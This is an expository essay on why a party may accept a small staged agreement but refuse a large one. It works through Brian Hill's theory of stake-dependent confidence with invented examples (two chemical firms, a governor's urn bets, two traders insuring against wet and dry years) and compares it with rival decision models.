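# Staged agreements when a party will commit at low stakes but not at high stakes

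## Saying yes to a small deal and no to a large one

A staged agreement is an exchange that the parties divide into parts, starting each part only after the one before it. In a full agreement, they accept or refuse the whole exchange in one decision. Parties often stage an agreement when one of them will commit at low stakes but not at high stakes. For instance, importers often place a small order with a new supplier before a large one. Two fields bear on why parties do this: decision theory, which studies how a party should choose when it is unsure of the facts, and game theory, which studies choices whose results depend on what others choose.

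Arden and Belmont are two invented firms that own neighbouring chemical depots at twenty sites along a river. A leak at one depot can damage the other, and the firms could share a network of sensors and barriers that covers both. The network costs each firm $1 million per site. If it works, it prevents $2 million of damage to each firm per site, a net gain of $1 million. If it fails, each firm loses the $1 million it spent per site. The design is the same everywhere, so the network will work at all twenty sites or at none, and both firms put the chance that it works at 6 in 10. Arden offers to equip every site. Belmont's directors agree to a trial at one site but refuse the same terms for all twenty.

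An agreement here is an exchange in which each party does something on condition that the other does its part, and a stage is one portion of that exchange, such as a single site. A commitment is a promise or an act that a party cannot take back without losing something. The status quo is what each party keeps if it agrees to nothing, which for Belmont means its money and its unprotected depots. The stakes are how much a party can gain or lose by a decision, which is $1 million either way for the trial and $20 million either way for the full agreement. Stakes could be measured by the worst outcome that either option could bring, or by the largest difference between the two options. The decision theorist Brian Hill (2016) leaves the choice of measure open in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*.

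A probability is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how likely a party thinks an event is, so 6 in 10 is 0.6. Utility is a number for how much a party values an outcome. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. On the standard account of rational choice, a party should pick the option with the highest expected utility. Hill sets out this account in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* before proposing a replacement. If Belmont's directors count utility in dollars, one site is worth 0.6 × $1 million − 0.4 × $1 million, or $200,000, and twenty sites are worth $4 million. The same calculation holds for Arden. By both firms' best estimates, then, the full agreement is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off, and it is worth twenty times as much as the trial that Belmont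 accepts.

### Four reasons for the refusal

Belmont's directors may not be confident enough in their beliefs to make so large a decision. The figure of 0.6 is a best guess from thin evidence. They are modestly confident that the chance of success lies between 0.55 and 0.65, but highly confident only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.8. Modest confidence is enough for a $1 million decision, and the trial makes money on average anywhere in the narrower range. For $20 million the directors want high confidence, and over the wider range the full agreement could be worth anything from an average loss of $4 million to an average gain of $12 million. They cannot rank it against the status quo, so they keep the status quo. They are following a rule of stake-dependent confidence, formally modeled by Hill, which lets a belief guide a decision only if the party holds it with confidence that matches the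 stakes.

Aversion to large losses would lead to the same refusal. Suppose Belmont is worth $25 million. Losing $1 million would be a nuisance, but losing $20 million would nearly ruin the firm, and the chance of gaining $20 million would not make up for that. The directors could be certain of the 0.6 and still refuse.

Perhaps, instead, the directors trust the sensors and distrust Arden, which could skimp on maintaining its half of the network while Belmont's half kept protecting Arden. A reliable partner keeps an agreement if the other side does, and an unreliable partner breaks it when it would gain by doing so. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) models this situation as the partial-trust game. One player can walk out, which leaves both at zero, or can choose how far to trust the other. If the other player cooperates, both gain, and greater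 trust increases both gains. If the other player defects, it gains even more and the trusting player loses, and greater trust increases both the defector's gain and the trusting player's loss.

Finally, the directors may fear exploitation once they can no longer recover what they have contributed. Barriers that Belmont has built to fit Arden's equipment are worth little without it. Once all twenty sites are ready, Arden could demand a larger share of the savings, and Belmont would have to pay or write off what it had built. If the contract left the division of savings open, Arden could do this without breaching it. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

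### A test that tells the reasons apart

Each of these reasons can lead a party to accept one site and refuse twenty, and a trial may weaken any of them. A year at one site could show whether the sensors work, whether Arden maintains its half, and whether it tries to reopen the terms. The success of a staged agreement is therefore poor evidence of why a party refused the full one.

We can separate them by asking whether dividing the deal would help if the parties learned nothing new between stages and nobody could withdraw. Learning nothing new means that the first site produces no sensor results and no information about how the partner behaves. Being unable to withdraw means that neither party can undo a stage it has accepted, or hold back a later one to punish the other or get better terms. Each stage still needs separate agreement, which a party gives or refuses on that stage's merits.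 If agreeing to the first site bound Belmont to all twenty, the directors would in effect be deciding on the full agreement at once.

Dividing the deal can help when a party refuses because it lacks confidence. Belmont's directors now make twenty separate decisions, each about $1 million. They accept every time, because they need only modest confidence that the chance of success is at least 0.55. The network ends up covering every site, although the directors know no more than they did at the start. Hill describes the same pattern in betting. A person may be willing to spend $10 betting on an uncertain event, whatever she already holds, yet have no settled preference about spending $10,000 on a thousand such bets.

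This breaks transitivity, the rule in most theories of choice that a party who prefers B to A and C to B must also prefer C to A. Under Hill's weaker version of the rule, the person has no preference between her original position and the thousand bets, so her preferences never form a cycle.

Staging can help, but whether it does depends on how the party measures its stakes. If the directors consider only what the next site adds, the twentieth decision is as small as the first. If they consider their worst possible total loss, the twentieth decision has stakes almost as high as the full agreement, and they may well stop before they reach it.

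**Large losses.** Dividing the deal does not help a party that is averse to large losses if the stages share one risk and the party keeps count of its total exposure. Such a party accepts a stage only if it improves the party's total position. If it would accept all twenty stages in turn, its position after the last would have to be better than its position before the first, so it would have accepted the full agreement at the outset. Suppose that Belmont's directors value money by its logarithm, a standard assumption under which every doubling of wealth counts the same. If Belmont is worth $25 million and the chance of success is 0.6, their ideal number of sites is five, and they will accept five whether they are offered the sites one at a time or any number at once. The example depends on the shared risk. If the network could work at one site and fail at the next, gains at some sites would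 offset losses at others, and twenty sites would look much less dangerous.

This reason can explain only some refusals. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* points out that a party that maximises expected utility, with a smooth utility function, will take a small enough share of any bet that favours it, and will be almost indifferent to risk even over quite sizable sums. The declining value of extra wealth therefore does not plausibly explain why people turn down favourable bets of $10, $100 or $1,000. It can explain why a firm worth $25 million will not risk $20 million, but it would be a weak explanation if Belmont were worth $10 billion.

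Loss aversion, in the psychologists' sense, means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. If that weight is constant, it cannot explain Belmont's pattern. At a 0.6 chance of success, the deal is acceptable as long as losses count for less than 1.5 times as much as gains, whether it covers one site or twenty. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* reports weights between 1.25 and 1.45 overall, with only a small and usually insignificant decrease at small stakes. Directors with those weights would accept both deals. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, dispute that the weight is constant. They re-ran an earlier set of decision tasks after removing features that set losses apart from gains, such as differences in their size, and they conclude that the extra weight is absent for small losses. On their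 view, loss aversion could produce a yes to one site and a no to twenty, but it would still fail the test because of the argument from total exposure.

**Fear of the partner.** Dividing the deal does not help here either. If Arden is unreliable and cheats at the first site, it loses nothing, because Belmont does not find out and could not respond if it did. So Arden can cheat at every site, and twenty small betrayals harm Belmont as much as one large one. Staging protects a party against its partner through information and the threat of ending the deal, and the test removes both. A timetable without inspections between the stages would therefore be worth very little to Belmont.

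Some partners may be an exception because they apply their scruples to each decision separately, and so are honest over $1 million every time but dishonest over $20 million. Dividing the deal would by itself help with such a partner. *One Step at a Time* (2020), a study of groups whose members must all contribute for a joint effort to succeed, assumes that people are more confident of each other's contributions at low stakes than at high ones.

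**Sunk contributions.** In a hold-up problem, Arden can extract better terms only by threatening to hold back, and the test's ban on withdrawal rules out that threat. Belmont would then have no reason to refuse the full agreement, so dividing it into stages would add nothing. Outside the test, Arden can make the threat, and stages matter because Belmont has less at risk at any one time and Arden still has later gains to lose.

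### The results to be explained

*Starting Small and Commitment* models a long partnership in which neither side knows the other's type, the two sides set the stakes together, and each decides for itself whether to cooperate or betray. In the most efficient outcomes the partners can sustain, the stakes generally start small and grow. Two good types can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at the beginning. *One Step at a Time* finds that groups that have succeeded at one level of stakes are more likely to succeed again when the next increase is smaller.

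Experiments support some of this. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016), in *Starting Small*, had people play the prisoner's dilemma twice. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. The players could divide the stakes between the two rounds, and they found the division that paid best, in which the second round was larger than the first but not too much larger. They also gained more from this division than players did when the experimenters imposed it, which suggests that choosing to start small has some value of its own.

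The central results on confidence concern markets. Hill considers traders who demand more confidence at higher stakes and who keep what they have when undecided. A set of trades counts as an improvement only if everyone who takes part strictly prefers the result, and an outcome is Pareto optimal when no such improvement remains. Under most standard theories, traders who are not at an optimum can always reach one through a single set of trades that they all accept. Hill shows that this can fail when confidence must rise with the stakes. Even a planner who knew every trader's preferences and had unlimited computing power might be unable to propose a single acceptable set of trades that reaches an optimum. In some of these cases the traders can reach one in several smaller steps, but in others no finite number of steps is enough.

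Hill suggests that this may help explain why the public resists large reforms that most economists think beneficial, particularly after a shock such as the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, when people have reason to doubt their own beliefs. Smaller reforms in the same direction might win acceptance, but they might stop short of the optimum. The model also implies that markets should settle more slowly after a crash, though Hill knew of no empirical tests of this.

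## Confidence that has to rise with the stakes

Belmont's directors have one estimate, a 0.6 chance that the network works, and they find it good enough for one site but not for twenty. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, starts from a similar case. A regional governor must decide whether to allow a factory near maize farms. Meteorologists disagree about the chance that its fumes will reach the crops, but he thinks a figure of at most 1 in 100,000 fairly represents their views, and he approves the factory on that basis. After the project falls through, a developer proposes to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. The chance that its pollen will reach ordinary maize is the same, because it depends on the same weather, but the benefits and the possible damage are both a thousand times larger. The same calculation favours approving this project too, but he hesitates because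 he is not sure enough of the figure to base so large a decision on it.

Hill defends the governor with the maxim behind stake-dependent confidence: the higher the stakes, the more confidence a party needs in a belief to act on it. To turn this maxim into a method for making decisions, he needs a way to record how confident a party is in each belief and to specify how much confidence is enough.

### Confidence as a family of nested sets

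Confidence in this sense is separate from probability. Suppose a person has watched a million draws from one urn, half of them black, and knows only that a second urn contains black and white balls. She may put the chance of black at 0.5 for both urns, but she is much surer of the figure for the first.

A confidence ranking represents the difference. It is a family of sets of probability distributions, each set lying inside the next larger one. A probability distribution assigns a probability to every possible state of affairs. Each set corresponds to a level of confidence, and a party holds a belief at that level if the belief is true of every distribution in the set. Fewer beliefs are true throughout a larger set, and the party has the most confidence in those that are.

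Hill illustrates this with an analyst who has data on how often a nuclear reactor component fails under extreme conditions. The data give a 95% confidence interval for the probability of failure of 0.0002 to 0.0005, and a 99% interval of 0.00005 to 0.00065. If she has nothing else to go on, these intervals supply two nested sets of probabilities. The belief that the probability is at most 0.00065 holds throughout both sets. The belief that it is at least 0.0002 holds throughout the smaller set but not throughout the larger one, which reaches down to 0.00005. So she is more confident in the first belief than in the second.

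Suppose the component is worth using only if its probability of failure is below 0.0006. She can rely on its being that low at the 95% level but not at the 99% level. Hill imagines a decision maker who insists on a 99.9% interval for a nuclear installation but accepts a 95% interval for a smelting plant, where a failure would do less harm. The same data could then justify using the component in the smelting plant but leaving it out of the nuclear installation.

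Only the order of the sets matters, not the percentages. A party has to say which of two beliefs it is surer of, but not how much surer. Hill also requires the sets to widen gradually. For example, the range for a probability cannot jump from 0.3 to 0.7 at one confidence level to 0.1 to 0.9 at the next. If the smallest set contains a single distribution, the party has a best estimate of every probability, even if it has little trust in those estimates.

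A confidence ranking can also describe a group. In his 2016 paper, Hill suggests letting each distribution represent one member's opinion. For a country, the smallest set of distributions might contain the views of cabinet ministers, a larger set might add the rest of the government, and a still larger one might include all elected representatives. A state could then sign a small agreement because its ministers share the necessary beliefs, but refuse a large one because its parliament does not.

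The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, already reports its findings in a similar form. As Hill (2025) notes in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, it states probability and confidence separately. In 2021 it judged with high confidence that equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is likely to be between 2.5°C and 4°C. It judged with only medium confidence that the warming is very likely to be below 5°C.

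### How much confidence a decision needs

The cautiousness coefficient is the function that assigns a set from the ranking to each level of stakes. Higher stakes never lead to a smaller set. Belmont's coefficient gives the range from 0.55 to 0.65 at $1 million and from 0.4 to 0.8 at $20 million. Arden could have the same ranking but a less cautious coefficient that still gives the narrower range at $20 million. The two firms would then agree about the sensors and about how sure anyone can be of them, but only Arden would accept the full agreement.

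In the 2013 paper, Hill measures the stakes of an option by its worst possible outcome, so capping Belmont's losses would lower the stakes even if the possible gain stayed the same. The 2016 paper covers any measure that meets a few conditions, such as ranking every pair of choices and changing smoothly as the options change. It assigns stakes to the choice between two options, whereas the 2013 paper assigns them to each option separately.

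The party also needs a rule for choosing once it has the right set. The 2013 paper uses maxmin expected utility, which judges each option by its lowest expected utility on any distribution in the set. A party prefers option f to option g if

min over p in D(f) of E_p[u(f)] > min over p in D(g) of E_p[u(g)].

Here E_p[u(f)] is the expected utility of f on the distribution p, and D(f) is the set that the cautiousness coefficient picks for the stakes of f. The 2016 paper uses unanimity. A party prefers f to g only if

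E_p[u(f)] > E_p[u(g)] for every p in D(f, g),

where D(f, g) is the set for the stakes of the choice between them. If neither option does better on every distribution, the party has no preference, and it keeps the status quo if there is one.

Hill gives an example of how weak evidence can be enough under unanimity when little is at stake. A person has seen fifteen draws from an urn, nine of them black. Someone offers her a bet that is favourable if more than 40% of the balls are black. A standard statistical test rejects the hypothesis that 40% are black at the 10% significance level but not at the stricter 5% level. She could reasonably take a small version of the bet and have no preference between taking and declining a version 100,000 times larger.

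Both rules lead Belmont to turn down the twenty sites, but under maxmin the directors actually prefer the status quo, because the worst average is a loss. The rules give different results if the directors have already signed for all twenty sites and can cancel free of charge. The directors would cancel under maxmin but keep the contract under unanimity, because cancelling, like signing, does not do better on every distribution.

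Unanimity therefore favours the status quo, and this is cautious only if the status quo is safe. If a party measures stakes by the worst outcome of either option, a dangerous status quo raises the confidence the party needs before changing it. For example, a town below a cracked dam could put off an untried repair partly because the risk of the dam bursting raises the confidence the town needs in the repair.

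Sometimes no status quo remains and the party has to choose. Hill distinguishes two ways of doing so. The party can respect its confidence by using only the set that the stakes call for and falling back on a rule such as maxmin. Or it can go on hunches and use the smallest set in its ranking, like an entrepreneur who follows a gut feeling. Belmont's directors would refuse the twenty sites if they respected their confidence and accept them if they went on hunches.

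### The same bet at two sizes

Hill's main numerical example, from the 2013 paper, is a simplified version of the governor's problem. An urn holds one million balls, each red or blue. The governor knows for certain that at least 990,000 are blue and at least one is red. His advisers, urn experts who have not counted the balls, estimate that at most ten are red. Each extra dollar is worth the same to him. He considers two bets on the next ball drawn.

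| Bet | If blue | If red | Average if 1% are red | Average if ten balls are red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +$10,000 | −$1 million | −$100 | +$9,989.90 |
| Large | +$10 million | −$1 billion | −$100,000 | +$9,989,900 |

The governor accepts the small bet and refuses the large one. When he could lose $1 million, he trusts his advisers, and even their most pessimistic estimate makes the small bet worth $9,989.90 on average. When he could lose $1 billion, he relies only on what he knows for certain. As many as 10,000 balls could be red, and at that 1% chance of red, the large bet loses $100,000 on average. He makes the same two choices under unanimity. Over the wider set of probabilities, the large bet's average value could be anything from −$100,000 to almost $10 million, so he has no preference and keeps the status quo.

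Expected utility cannot produce this pattern if utility is linear in money. Both bets break even when the chance of red is 10/1,010, or just under 1%. Any single probability below that makes both bets worth taking, and any above it makes neither worth taking.

Replacing the single probability with a fixed set of distributions does not explain why a party would accept the small bet and refuse the large one. The maxmin model that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989 uses one set for every decision. Because every outcome of the large bet is a thousand times bigger, the same distribution is worst for both bets, and the large bet's worst average is a thousand times the small bet's, with the same sign. Truman Bewley's unanimity model also uses one fixed set, so if the small bet beats the status quo on every distribution in that set, the large bet does too. Under either model, a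 party must be equally cautious about both bets, however cautious it is.

### Do wants alter beliefs?

Decision theorists normally keep beliefs and tastes separate. How likely a leak is should not depend on how bad the leak would be. The governor seems to break this rule, because he works with ten balls in a million when the stakes are low and with 1% when they are high.

Hill replies that the governor has the same beliefs both times. He is always certain that at most 1% of the balls are red, and always fairly confident that at most ten are. The stakes affect only which of these beliefs he is willing to act on. In his later defence of the theory, Hill gives the example of Ann and Bob, who have the same confidence ranking for an urn that nobody has sampled. Each considers a bet on black with $1 billion at stake. Ann's cautiousness coefficient gives the full range of probabilities from 0 to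 1, while Bob's gives only the range from 0.25 to 0.75. Like Bob, Ann believes that the probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75, but she is not comfortable relying on that belief when so much is at stake.

A theorem in the 2013 paper supports this. If two parties have the same utilities and the same confidence ranking, one is more averse to uncertainty than the other exactly when its coefficient gives a set at least as large at every level of stakes. Their difference in aversion therefore comes entirely from the coefficient, which Hill treats as a taste. A fixed-set maxmin model cannot separate this taste from confidence. A party that uses the range from 0.25 to 0.75 may have grounds for ruling out the extremes, or it may just be bolder than a party that uses the whole range.

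This answers the objection logically, and it suggests a useful way to divide public decisions: experts supply the ranking and officials supply the coefficient. But people may not keep the two separate. Directors who dislike a deal could understate their confidence, or talk themselves out of it, and their refusal would look just like Belmont's. An observer would have to see choices at several levels of stakes to tell a doubtful party from a cautious one. In both papers, the observer must also choose a measure of stakes beforehand.

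### Independence and transitivity

The independence axiom requires a party that prefers one option to another to keep that preference when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. To a governor who values money linearly, the small urn bet is worth the same as a 1-in-1,000 chance of the large one and otherwise nothing. He therefore breaks the axiom by accepting the small bet and refusing the large one.

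In Hill's 2013 model, lowering the stakes can never make an option less attractive relative to a sure amount. If a party would rather risk losing $1,000 than pay $250 for certain, it must also prefer risking $50 to paying $12.50 for certain. The reverse does not follow, because a party may be willing to gamble with $50 but not with $1,000. Adding the reverse implication would reduce Hill's model to fixed-set maxmin, so the two models differ only in that implication.

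Hill's 2016 axioms make similar changes for a party that sometimes has no preference. He requires independence only where the party has a preference both before and after the mixing. He requires transitivity in full only where the party holds the two starting preferences at stakes at least as high as those of the final choice. He also adds a consistency axiom, under which a party that can choose between two options at high stakes can still choose between them at lower stakes. Together with some standard conditions, these axioms hold exactly when a confidence ranking, a cautiousness coefficient and a utility function reproduce the party's preferences under unanimity. If the party has a preference between every pair of options, the ranking reduces to a single distribution and the model becomes ordinary expected utility.

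A common argument for the stricter axioms is that anyone who breaks them can be led into a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The usual version assumes that a party would buy or sell a bet at the same price, and that this price rises in proportion to the bet. Hill sees no reason to accept either assumption. Someone who knows only that an urn of 100 balls holds at least 10 black and at least 20 white ones might pay no more than $100,000 for a $1 million bet on black, and sell the bet for no less than $800,000. For a $1 bet on black, she might well pay more than 10 cents.

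She is still safe from a Dutch book. The sets are nested, so any bet she accepts, at any stakes, must at least break even on every distribution in the smallest set. Bets that all at least break even on the same distribution cannot add up to a certain loss.

Nesting also rules out cycles under unanimity. If a party preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, then A would have a higher expected utility than itself on any distribution in the smallest set.

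Cycles can return when a party has to choose and combines maxmin with stakes that are set for each pair of options. In Hill's own example, the first option pays $500 for certain. The second pays $4,100 if some event happens and loses $2,000 if it does not. The third pays $1,000 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. When a pair includes the option that could lose $2,000, the party considers every probability of the event from 0.4 to 0.8. Otherwise it uses its best estimate of 0.6.

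The party prefers the first option to the second, because the second has a worst average of $440. It prefers the second to the third, because a $2,000 loss is possible in that comparison and it therefore values the third at only $400. But no loss is possible when it compares the third with the first, so it uses 0.6, values the third at $600 and prefers it. A trader could charge this party a small fee for each swap, bring it back to the option it started with, and repeat the process.

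The cycle disappears if the party fixes the stakes of each option separately, because the options are then worth $500, $440 and $600 no matter what they are compared with. Hill proves that, under a standard continuity condition, any transitive way of filling in the missing preferences must in effect assign stakes this way. A party that uses maxmin therefore has good reason to measure stakes option by option.

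These replies answer the charge that the theory is inconsistent, but they don't show that refusing is wise. In his 2025 slides, Hill quotes the philosopher John Broome, who argues that a lack of firm probabilities is no reason to give up expected value, and that people should do their best with the probabilities they have. Ignoring this advice can be expensive. If the urn holds ten red balls, the governor's refusal costs him almost $10 million on average, and if it holds 10,000, the refusal saves him $100,000. The theory also sets no limit on how cautious a coefficient may be, so any refusal is consistent with it as long as the ranking contains a wide enough set.

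Hill replies that expected value doesn't account for how good the evidence is. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of a disease at 2/3 for two patients, one with consistent test results and one with contradictory results. On Broome's approach, the doctor must recommend the same invasive treatment to both. This is a good reason to let confidence affect the decision, though it doesn't settle how much. Critics of departures from expected utility also raise arguments about sequences of choices, but Hill thinks these matter less than expected utility's failures when evidence is poor.

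### Rival explanations and the evidence

Ordinary risk aversion can produce the urn pattern if the governor's utility is not linear in money. Counting the balls would distinguish the two explanations. If everyone knew that exactly ten were red, every set in the ranking would give the same probability, so a governor who had refused the large bet only for lack of confidence would accept it, while a risk-averse governor would still refuse. Hill also suggests using the first ball to set the contents of a second urn. The governor would then win or lose chances in a further lottery instead of money, so the curvature of his utility for money would not affect his choice.

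The smooth ambiguity model, which Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji published in 2005, is a closer rival. A party in this model assigns a weight μ(p) to each distribution p, and values an option at

Σ μ(p) φ(E_p[u(f)]).

The function φ expresses the party's attitude to uncertainty. If φ is curved so that bad averages count for more than good ones, the party dislikes not knowing which distribution is right. This model can produce the governor's two choices. Suppose he gives equal weight to two possible chances of red, 1% and ten in a million, and φ(x) = −exp(−x/100,000), with x in dollars. He then values the small bet above the status quo and the large one below it.

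Hill's case against the model needs a stronger assumption, that the governor uses the 1% figure for every rescaled or shifted version of the bet in which he could lose more than $10 million. Hill proves that if the governor is also averse to uncertainty, φ must be a straight line over the relevant range. The model then reduces to expected utility over that range, and the governor has to refuse the small bet too. So the smooth model cannot reproduce a clean switch from one set of beliefs to another, but it could still explain why a party accepts small deals and refuses large ones.

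Hill also questions whether the smooth model describes a rational party. If the governor can put exact weights on the distributions, he can combine them into a single probability, just as a 20% chance of a 50% chance is a 10% chance. It is unclear why he should not use that probability. Marinacci defends the model by arguing that people may reasonably treat randomness in the world differently from their own ignorance of how it works. Hill objects that this brings confidence, which is part of belief, into a function that is supposed to express only taste.

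Robert Nau had developed a theory much like Hill's by 1992. As Hill describes it, Nau attaches a confidence number to upper and lower probabilities, and his model is a special case of the 2016 model with a particular measure of stakes. Nau has no separate cautiousness coefficient, so his model cannot distinguish a party that is unsure of its beliefs from one that is reluctant to act on its beliefs.

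Fixed-set maxmin implies that a party's aversion to uncertainty stays the same when every outcome rises by the same sure amount, and when every outcome is multiplied by the same number. Hill reports that people's choices in experiments fit neither prediction, citing Baillon and Placido (2019) and Abdellaoui and colleagues (2024). That counts against fixed-set maxmin as a description of how people choose. It gives weaker support to Hill's own theory, because the smooth model also allows aversion to change with the stakes, and because his maxim specifically requires more caution as the stakes rise.

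A more direct test would offer people the same bet at several stakes, on an urn whose balls they have counted and on one whose balls they have not. If raising the stakes made them equally more cautious about both urns, risk aversion would be enough to explain it. If it made them more cautious only about the uncounted urn, risk aversion could not be the reason, and the remaining explanations would be Hill's theory and models such as smooth ambiguity.

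## How a large trade is refused and smaller ones accepted

Refusing a bet mainly affects the person who refuses, but refusing a trade also stops the people who wanted to trade with her. In section 5 of his 2016 paper, Hill asks whether traders with stake-dependent confidence can reach a Pareto optimum, and how many rounds of trading it takes.

A round, or step, is one set of simultaneous trades among any number of people. An optimum is accessible in m steps if m successive rounds lead to it and everyone who trades in a round strictly prefers what they hold afterward to what they held just before.

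People who use one fixed set of probability distributions for every decision never need more than one step. If such a person prefers each new holding to the one before, she also prefers the last to the first, so she would have accepted the whole change at once. This reasoning fails when confidence depends on the stakes. Hill shows in Proposition 4 that traders may start from a position that they could all improve on, but have no optimum accessible in one step. In Proposition 5, he shows that there may be no optimum accessible in any finite number of steps. He proves each result by constructing a two-trader market in which it holds.

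### A swap that one trader turns down

Two traders face either a wet year or a dry one. The cautious trader will have 1,125 in a wet year and 375 in a dry one. Her partner will have the reverse, so their total is 1,500 either way. Both dislike risk. The obvious deal is for her to give him 375 in a wet year and receive 375 from him in a dry one. Each would then have 750 for certain, which economists call full insurance.

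The partner maximises expected utility and puts the chance of a wet year at 0.5. The cautious trader's ranking is also centred on 0.5, but she considers a wider range of probabilities for larger trades. Hill measures the stakes by the largest change that a trade makes to her holding in either state, so smaller trades have lower stakes. This measure resembles one of Hill's five example measures, which uses the largest difference in utility instead of in the amounts held. Her range extends on each side of 0.5 by 0.001 times the largest change in her holding, up to a limit of 0.45. For a trade of 100, she considers every probability from 0.4 to 0.6.

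Her risk aversion is 2 on a standard scale where 0 means indifference to risk and 1 means logarithmic utility. At 2, the utility of an amount x is −1/x. If p is the probability of a wet year, the full swap is at least as good for her as keeping what she has when

1/750 ≤ p/1,125 + (1 − p)/375,

which holds for p up to 0.75. The swap costs her money in wet years, so it looks worse the likelier a wet year is, and only the top of her range matters. A trade of 375 extends that range to 0.875. She therefore has no preference between the swap and what she holds, and she keeps what she holds.

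By her best estimate, she gives up a lot by refusing the swap. At even odds, her risky holding is worth as much to her as a certain 562.5, and the swap would give her 750.

Her partner could offer better terms, but doing so also raises the stakes. If he left her with 900 in both years, her dry-year holding would change by 525, and she would consider probabilities up to the limit of 0.95. To prove Proposition 4, Hill has to rule out every such offer the partner would make. Hill says the numbers in the example do this, but the result depends on the partner's risk aversion, which he doesn't give. If the partner's risk aversion is also 2, he will accept no less than 562.5 for himself, which leaves at most 937.5 for her. Even that offer looks good to her only at probabilities up to 0.9, so no single trade works. If his risk aversion is 4, he would accept 467 for certain and leave her 1,033. That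 looks good to her at probabilities up to just over 0.95, so she would accept, and one trade would reach an optimum.

### Why the refused outcome is still the optimum

Full insurance is optimal even though one of the traders won't agree to it, because optimality depends on small trades, whereas people decide whether to accept a proposed trade based on its size.

*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) summarises the standard result for people who each have a fixed set of plausible distributions. If total wealth is the same in every state, allocations that give each person a constant amount are Pareto optimal exactly when their sets share at least one distribution. Hill derives a similar condition for his traders, using the narrow sets they apply to the smallest trades. Roughly, an allocation is optimal if it would be optimal for people who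 always chose as though stakes were lowest.

In the example, both traders' narrowest beliefs agree on a probability of 0.5, so they have no reason to bet against each other and only full insurance is optimal. From any other allocation, there is always some small trade they would both prefer. But the cautious trader judges large trades using a wide range of probabilities, and at some of those she would lose by moving to full insurance in one large trade.

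Rigotti and Shannon studied equilibria that everyone prefers to their starting position, in markets where each person's set of probabilities is fixed. Hill notes that when confidence depends on the stakes, a market may have equilibria but none of this kind.

### Dividing the swap

The calculations below use Hill's numbers, but his paper does not work out what happens when these two traders divide their swap.

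Let the gap be the distance between the cautious trader's holding in either year and 750. It starts at 375, and full insurance closes it. Suppose each trade is on even terms, so that she receives in a dry year exactly what she gives up in a wet one. The partner always accepts, because such a trade reduces his risk without changing his average. For a trade that reduces the gap from d to e, her range reaches

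0.5 + (d − e)/1,000,

and the trade looks good to her for probabilities up to

0.5 + 375(d + e)/(562,500 + de).

She accepts if the second number is at least as large as the first.

| Gap before and after | Amount swapped | Her range reaches | Looks good up to | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 375 to 0 | 375 | 0.875 | 0.750 | No |
| 375 to 187.5 | 187.5 | 0.688 | 0.833 | Yes |
| 187.5 to 0 | 187.5 | 0.688 | 0.625 | No |
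| 375 to 90 | 285 | 0.785 | 0.792 | Yes |
| 90 to 20 | 70 | 0.570 | 0.573 | Yes |
| 20 to 5 | 15 | 0.515 | 0.517 | Yes |
| 5 to 0 | 5 | 0.505 | 0.503 | No |

If the traders divide the swap into equal halves, she accepts the first half and refuses the second. Because the halves are equal, she considers the same range of probabilities and is equally cautious both times. But the protection from the second half benefits her less, because the first half has already brought her two holdings much closer together.

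Steps work better when they shrink along with the benefit. She accepts trades that reduce the gap from 375 to 90, then to 20, then to 5. A trade on even terms can close at most four-fifths of the remaining gap, so she could keep accepting ever smaller trades forever.

On even terms, staging can bring this trader close to full insurance, but she never accepts the trade that would close the gap completely. For a last step of size d, her range reaches 0.5 + d/1,000, but the trade looks good to her only up to 0.5 + d/1,500. A smaller d doesn't help, because it shrinks both margins in the same proportion. She would accept the last step only if her coefficient were no higher than 1/1,500, and in that case she would have accepted the full swap at the start.

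She misses only a small part of the gain from the full swap. At even odds, the first trade in the shrinking sequence raises the value of her position from 562.5 to 739.2, which is 94% of that gain. The second trade brings this to 99.7%. The third adds only 0.5 to the value, so if each trade had even a modest cost to arrange, she would have good reason to stop after two. If the swap is split into equal halves instead, she stops at 75% of the gain.

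### When no sequence is long enough

The last step fails on even terms, but the partner might offer her better ones. Suppose his risk aversion is also 2 and the first trade has left her with 840 in a wet year and 660 in a dry one. He offers her 760 in both years and keeps 740. Her largest change is 100, so she considers probabilities up to 0.6, and the offer looks good to her even at 0.6. He gains too, because certainty is worth more to him than the 10 he gives up on average. The parties thus reach an optimum in two steps, so the example can prove Proposition 4 but, with this partner, not Proposition 5.

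For Proposition 5, Hill changes the numbers so that no terms are acceptable. Both traders now have logarithmic utility, so they have less to gain from removing risk. The cautious trader's coefficient is also higher, at 2.5 when multiplied by total wealth, compared with 1.5 in the earlier example. She still starts with three-quarters of total wealth in one state and one-quarter in the other.

The proof limits the size of every acceptable trade. Each trader has a rate at which he or she would exchange a little wet-year money for a little dry-year money. This rate depends on the probabilities and on what the trader already holds. Two people can both gain from a trade only if their rates differ. The cautious trader has a range of rates because she considers a range of probabilities, and a larger trade widens her range of rates. Once that range includes her partner's rate, no trade can benefit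 both of them under at least one probability she takes seriously, so she will not prefer a trade that large on any terms he would accept.

At the start of this example, that probability is 0.9. If total wealth is again 1,500, the limit is a change of 240 in either state, well below the 375 that an even swap to full insurance requires. As the traders' holdings become more equal, their rates move closer together and the limit falls. Hill shows that every acceptable trade must leave at least a fixed share of the difference between her wet-year and dry-year holdings. With these numbers, the share is about 14%, so at least 2% of the original difference remains after two trades and at least 0.29% after three. No finite number of trades can bring it to zero.

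Hill calls this a considerable friction in the economy, and it does prevent the traders from reaching full insurance. But the proof sets only a minimum on how much they leave uninsured, and that minimum falls quickly. How much the friction harms them depends on how close the trades they accept bring them to full insurance, as it did for the equal halves and the shrinking steps.

### Matching the stages to the party's caution

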